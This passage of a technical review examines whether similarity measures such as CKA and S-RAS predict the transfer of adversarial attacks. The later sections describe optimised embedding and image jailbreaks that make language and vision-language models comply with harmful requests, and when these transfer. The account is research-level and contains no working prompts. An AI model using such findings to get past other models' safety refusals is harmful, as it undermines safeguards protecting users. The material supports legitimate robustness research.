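### Which layers match

Networks with the same architecture have matching layers. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts that CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random seeds, while several older measures could not. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, ran a similar test on ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of eight layers in one network, they checked whether the most similar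 layer in another network was the one at the same position. Linear CKA picked the right layer 94.4% of the time. Canonical correlation analysis, an older measure, picked it 12.5% of the time, no better than chance.

Networks with different architectures match less well. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 convolutional networks, from AlexNet to DenseNet201. For each pair of networks, they computed CKA for every pair of layers and averaged the results. These averages had a mean of 0.45 and ranged from 0.32 (VGG11 with batch normalisation and DenseNet201) to 0.57 (SqueezeNet and MNASNet). The scores for individual pairs of layers varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.99.

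The first layers were the most alike across networks, the middle layers were the least alike, and similarity rose again near the end. Klause and Bunzel suggest that early layers all detect edges and textures, while final layers all produce class scores. This fits the common explanation that adversarial examples transfer because networks share edge detectors.

The peak at the start may be partly an artefact. The most similar "layer" was DataParallel, which Klause and Bunzel describe as the first layer of every network. In PyTorch, the software these networks come from, DataParallel wraps the whole network to divide the work between processors, so its output is normally the network's final class scores. Similarity there would mean that the networks give similar answers, not that they detect the same edges.

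### Similarity as a predictor of transfer

An average over all pairs of layers includes many irrelevant comparisons, such as the first layer of one network with the last layer of another. Klause and Bunzel therefore also defined Diagonal Box Similarity, which averages CKA only over pairs of layers at roughly the same relative depth. This score had a wider range, from 0.40 to 0.75, and made networks of the same family stand out more clearly. Klause and Bunzel also tested whether similar networks share adversarial examples, using 14 variants of nine attacks.

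Neither score predicted transfer reliably. Klause and Bunzel computed four kinds of correlation between similarity and attack success, and no attack showed a consistent relationship across source networks. AlexNet, VGG and DenseNet showed signs of a relationship, but ResNet and RegNet showed none. Even AlexNet's high correlations meant little, because the success rates of attacks from AlexNet differed by only 7 percentage points across targets.

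A decision tree, which predicts a number by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs, seemed to do much better for some attacks. Its inputs were the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. The table shows how often its prediction was within one percentage point of the reported success rate, and how much it reduced the mean squared error compared with always predicting the average.

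| Attacks | Within one point | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 96% | 99% |
| Black-box, untargeted | 74% | 95% |
| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 91% | 98% |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 71% | 94% |
| White-box, targeted | 3% | −15% |
| White-box, untargeted | 4% | −34% |

The tree did worse than predicting the average for white-box attacks, which use the source network's gradients and are the usual basis for transfer. Its good results for the other attacks may not come from similarity. The number of layers almost identifies each network, so the tree could have learned which networks have high success rates without using the similarity score. Klause and Bunzel also split the data at random, so the same networks appeared in both training and testing. Testing on networks left out of training would be fairer.

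The success rates are hard to believe. Transferred attacks that search for the smallest harmful perturbation, such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, had average success rates of 92% to 93%, compared with 46% for untargeted PGD. Attacks on the source network itself succeeded only about 87% of the time. RegNet_X_32GF and ResNet152, which are among the most accurate of these networks, ranked as the most vulnerable, and SqueezeNet and AlexNet as the least.

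All of this would make sense if the reported "success rate" were actually the share of images that the target still classified correctly. The decision tree would then have done best on attacks that hardly transferred. The finding of no consistent correlation would hold either way, because Klause and Bunzel ignored the signs of the correlations.

### Alike on clean inputs but sensitive to different changes

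A more basic limitation of CKA as a predictor of transfer is that it depends only on the inputs in the sample. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states formally that a CKA score computed from a finite sample guarantees nothing about other inputs unless the sample is rich enough to determine the whole representation.

The layers diag(3, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 3) have equal sensitivity scores but different weak directions, and their CKA can be high despite this difference. Suppose all clean inputs lie on the line where both coordinates are equal. Each layer maps them onto a line with the same relative spacing, so CKA is exactly 1. But the first layer triples a perturbation of the first coordinate alone, and the second halves it. CKA is still 0.96 if the inputs vary a tenth as much across the line as along it.

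Clean images vary much more in some directions than in others. CKA gives very little weight to the directions in which they barely vary, but an attacker can still use those directions.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani therefore compare the layers' responses to small changes directly. They choose $k$ input directions, store them as the columns of a matrix $P$ and average over the inputs $x$:

$$G = \mathbb{E}_x\left[P^{\top} J(x)^{\top} J(x) P\right]$$

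Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian from the input to the layer. For any unit vector $v$, the number $v^{\top}Gv$ is the layer's average squared amplification of the direction $Pv$. If two layers have matrices $G_1$ and $G_2$, their Spectral Riemannian Alignment Score (S-RAS) is

$$S = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\left\|\log\left(G_1^{-1/2}\, G_2\, G_1^{-1/2}\right)\right\|_F\right)$$

The eigenvalues of the matrix inside the logarithm are ratios between the two layers' squared amplifications. The formula takes the root-mean-square of the logarithms of these ratios and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. In practice, the method first adds a small constant to the diagonal of each $G$ to make it invertible. For the two toy layers, the ratios are 36 and 1/36, so the score is 1/36, or about 0.03, even though CKA is close to 1.

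S-RAS also comes with a guarantee. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the average squared disturbances that random perturbations in the chosen directions cause in the two layers, using the adjusted matrices. Whatever mix of directions the perturbations favour,

$$S^{\sqrt{k}}\, T_1 \le T_2 \le S^{-\sqrt{k}}\, T_1$$

This is informative when $k$ is small but weak when $k$ is large. With 768 directions, two layers with a score of 0.9 could still differ by a factor of about 18.

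In the layer-matching test, S-RAS with 768 directions found the right layer 85.1% of the time when the directions were random and 93.8% when they were the directions in which the images varied most. It was no better than CKA at finding layers with the same function, but it measures whether two layers amplify the same input directions, which is much closer to what transfer requires.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani didn't test whether S-RAS predicts attack transfer. The score averages over images, so it can miss a direction that is dangerous for only one image. It also relies on the Jacobian, which may be inaccurate at the perturbation sizes that attackers use.

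### How adversarial training changes similarity

Adversarial training changes what layers represent as well as how strongly they react. *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani et al., 2022) used CKA to compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet. In ordinary networks, layers formed blocks, with high similarity within each block and low similarity between blocks. These blocks faded as the perturbation budget used in training grew, and distant layers became more alike. The representations of ordinary and adversarially trained networks had little in common, even when the networks shared an architecture and dataset.

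Cianfarani and colleagues also compared each layer's activations for clean and attacked images. In ordinary networks on the ImageNet subsets, the two were very similar for up to the first third of the layers, then diverged until CKA was close to zero at the end. In adversarially trained networks, they diverged only in about the last ten layers.

They took the first result to mean that early layers are robust even in ordinary networks. This seems to conflict with the retraining experiments, in which early layers mattered most for robustness. But CKA gives most weight to the directions in which images vary most, so a small, harmful change can pass through an early layer and barely affect the score.

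To study transfer, Cianfarani and colleagues made adversarial examples on one Wide ResNet, ran them through others of various widths and compared the layers' activations. When both networks had the same kind of training, early layers were very similar and transfer was highest. When the source was adversarially trained and the target was not, similarity dropped right after the first layer and transfer was poorest. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to the difference in representations but acknowledge that the study shows only correlations.

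In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found the opposite for adversarially trained sources. They built ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. They tested transfer on 2,000 ImageNet images, using four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack averaged gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

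| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Switching to an adversarially trained source lowered accuracy by 35 points on adversarially trained targets but by only 6 on ordinary ones. Numbers within a row are harder to compare, because the adversarially trained targets correctly classified about 59% to 69% of images without an attack.

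The two studies may disagree about transfer to ordinary targets because they used different strengths of adversarial training. Awad and colleagues trained with a budget of 2/255, while Cianfarani and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* had already found that a small training budget improves a source model and a large one makes it worse. The two studies also used different attacks and datasets, so only an experiment that varies the budget alone could settle the question.

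Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks all rely on meaningful parts of an object. In their example, an adversarially trained DenseNet121 responded mainly to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version responded more to feather texture and the background. Their suggestion is plausible, but a few example images can't show that shared features caused the transfer.

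Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani provide better evidence that networks with the same kind of training share sensitive directions. They used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 either conventionally or with one of three types of adversarial training. They used a few networks of each kind to compute smooth image distortions that should affect one group more than the other, then tested these distortions on new images and networks. The distortions clearly separated conventional networks from all three adversarially trained groups, and did it better than randomly chosen distortions, but they hardly distinguished two of the adversarially trained groups from each other. The experiment covered only 32 directions of smooth distortion and did not test the pixel perturbations that most attacks use.

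### Perturbations in models of the brain

Neuroscientists have run into the same problem with models that predict brain activity. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted a linear layer on top of each of 14 pretrained networks to predict brain-scan responses in areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. They did the same with adversarially trained ResNet-50s. All the models predicted the responses about equally well.

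Small perturbations computed with a single gradient step on an ordinary model strongly affected that model but had little effect on any other. Those computed on adversarially trained models transferred better, although they still worked best on their own model.

McNeal and Ratan Murty also compared the top singular vectors of the models' Jacobians, a nearly direct test of whether the models amplify the same directions. The cosine similarity between ordinary models' vectors was near zero. The vectors of adversarially trained models overlapped more with one another, but only modestly with those of ordinary models. Models could therefore predict the same brain responses well without amplifying similar directions.

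Some of the greater overlap among the adversarially trained models may come from their shared architecture, since they were all ResNet-50s while the ordinary models had many different architectures. Also, a cosine close to zero can still be far above the typical value for random directions in image space.

In a second test, each perturbation was enlarged until it changed the source model's prediction by a fixed amount. Adversarially trained models needed much larger perturbations, and these transferred well, especially to other adversarially trained models. Random noise of the same size had less effect, so size alone does not explain the transfer. Enlarging the perturbations from ordinary models to the same size would be a stricter control.

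The large perturbations visibly changed what the images showed. Those for the face area, for example, made images look either more or less face-like. Any model that responds to faces should react to such a change, so this transfer is less puzzling than the transfer of perturbations that people can't see.

### Attacks on the input and attacks on hidden features

All the attacks discussed so far change the input, even those designed to disturb a particular hidden layer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) calls these data-space attacks and contrasts them with representation-space attacks, which add a perturbation directly to a layer's activations. It argues that data-space attacks can transfer, while representation-space attacks generally don't unless the two models' hidden features are aligned.

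Their mathematical setting uses two networks that give the same output for every input but store their hidden features differently. The first network computes features $\phi(x)$ and combines them using a list of weights $w$, so that $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second applies an invertible matrix to the features and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top}w$$

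The two matrices cancel, so $\tilde{w} \cdot \tilde{\phi}(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. This holds for every input, so perturbing the input has the same effect on both networks' outputs. But if an attacker adds the same $\delta$ to the hidden features of each network, the first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. For these changes to be equal for every $\delta$, the matrix must satisfy $w^{\top}Q = w^{\top}$. $Q$ must therefore preserve the one direction that the output depends on, but the features don't all have to match.

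A rotation of the features can stop an attack from transferring. Suppose the first network stores the features (2, 5) for an input and outputs the first one, which is 2. The second network rotates all features by 90 degrees, so it stores (−5, 2) for the same input and outputs the second one, which is also 2. An attacker who subtracts 3 from the first feature changes the first network's output to −1. The same change turns the second network's features into (−8, 2), and its output is still 2. The attack fails on the second network because it changes a number that network doesn't use, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

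If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection in $H$ dimensions, one can calculate how much of the attack's effect survives. The best attack of a given Euclidean size on the first network points along $w$. The ratio of its effect on the second network to its effect on the first is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|_2^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. The average of $R$ is zero and its variance is $1/H$, so the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. Its chance of a large effect shrinks rapidly as the number of dimensions grows:

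$$P(|R| \ge t) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^2}{2}\right)$$

With 512 features, the probability that the attack keeps even a fifth of its strength in either direction is below 1 in 13,000.

A rotation leaves CKA at exactly 1 and $J^{\top}J$ unchanged, so neither CKA nor S-RAS can detect it. Neither measure can therefore show whether a representation-space attack will transfer. This limitation doesn't matter for studying ordinary transfer, because the rotation has no effect on attacks that change the input.

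Other choices of $Q$ show that low similarity doesn't rule out ordinary transfer. If the second network scales its features by diag(3, 0.5) and its later weights undo the scaling, both scores fall, but input perturbations still transfer perfectly.

### Representation-space attacks in practice

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. They computed universal perturbations that pushed images of one class towards another, adding them either to the pixels or to the activations of a hidden layer. The pixel perturbations fooled new networks almost as often as they fooled the networks they were computed on. Most of the hidden-layer perturbations failed on new networks, although some of those added at layer 1 transferred. Making the hidden-layer perturbations larger or computing them on up to seven networks at once did not help them transfer.

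We would expect this if separately trained networks learn similar features but store them in different channels. Reordering the channels to match before adding the perturbation would test that explanation. The pixel budgets were also very large, from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the largest budget would have let the attacker replace the whole image.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar result in language models. They used eight models in three groups, where models in the same group had the same hidden dimension. They optimised a set of vectors that enter a model in place of words and make it comply with harmful requests. The vectors mostly had no effect on other models in the same group, whereas earlier research had shown that attacks written as ordinary text can transfer. The optimisation was unstable, which the researchers say limits their conclusions about language models.

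These attacks did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions during training, giving 13 models including the original. Vectors computed on one version often worked just as well on the others. They then compared the models' activations on 100 text samples.

| Models compared | Average cosine between activations | CKA | Transfer |
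|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Strong |
| Independently developed models | Below 0.05 | About 0.4 to 0.99 | Mostly none |

The cosine compares the two models' activations neuron by neuron, so rotating one model's activations changes it. It separated the two groups clearly, while CKA was as high as 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. This fits the theory, but the high CKA scores may not mean much, because with only 100 samples and thousands of neurons, even unrelated layers can score highly. The formula Gupta and colleagues print also doesn't subtract the averages, and without that step any two models whose activations share a large constant part would score close to 1.

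The original puzzle came from two earlier studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They found that images optimised to make one such model comply with harmful requests did not work on others. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models that each combine an image encoder, a language model and a projector, which converts the encoder's output into vectors for the language model. They optimised text attacks on two models at a time and tested them on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and the attacks seemed to transfer better between models built on the same family of language model.

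Their explanation is that text is the shared input, while an image reaches the language model as vectors that depend on the projector, so an image attack behaves like a representation-space attack. To test this, they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised perturbations of the vectors that enter the language model, and these perturbations did transfer.

The paper's abstract attributes this transfer to similar features after the projector, but the measurements don't clearly support that. Gupta and colleagues report that no pair of models had similar features at that point, although CKA was high for some groups. Models that share a language model became very similar only by the final layer. A better explanation may be that the language models process the same vectors in similar ways, which doesn't require the projectors to produce similar outputs.

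It is also debatable whether an image attack counts as a representation-space attack, because pixels are an input to the whole model. In the mathematical setting, two models that compute the same function agree on every input, including adversarial ones, so an image attack would transfer perfectly between them. The failure of image attacks to transfer shows that these models respond differently to the altered images. Real networks often disagree on adversarial inputs. For example, Mamede and colleagues found that attacks on pixels transferred weakly between deepfake detectors.
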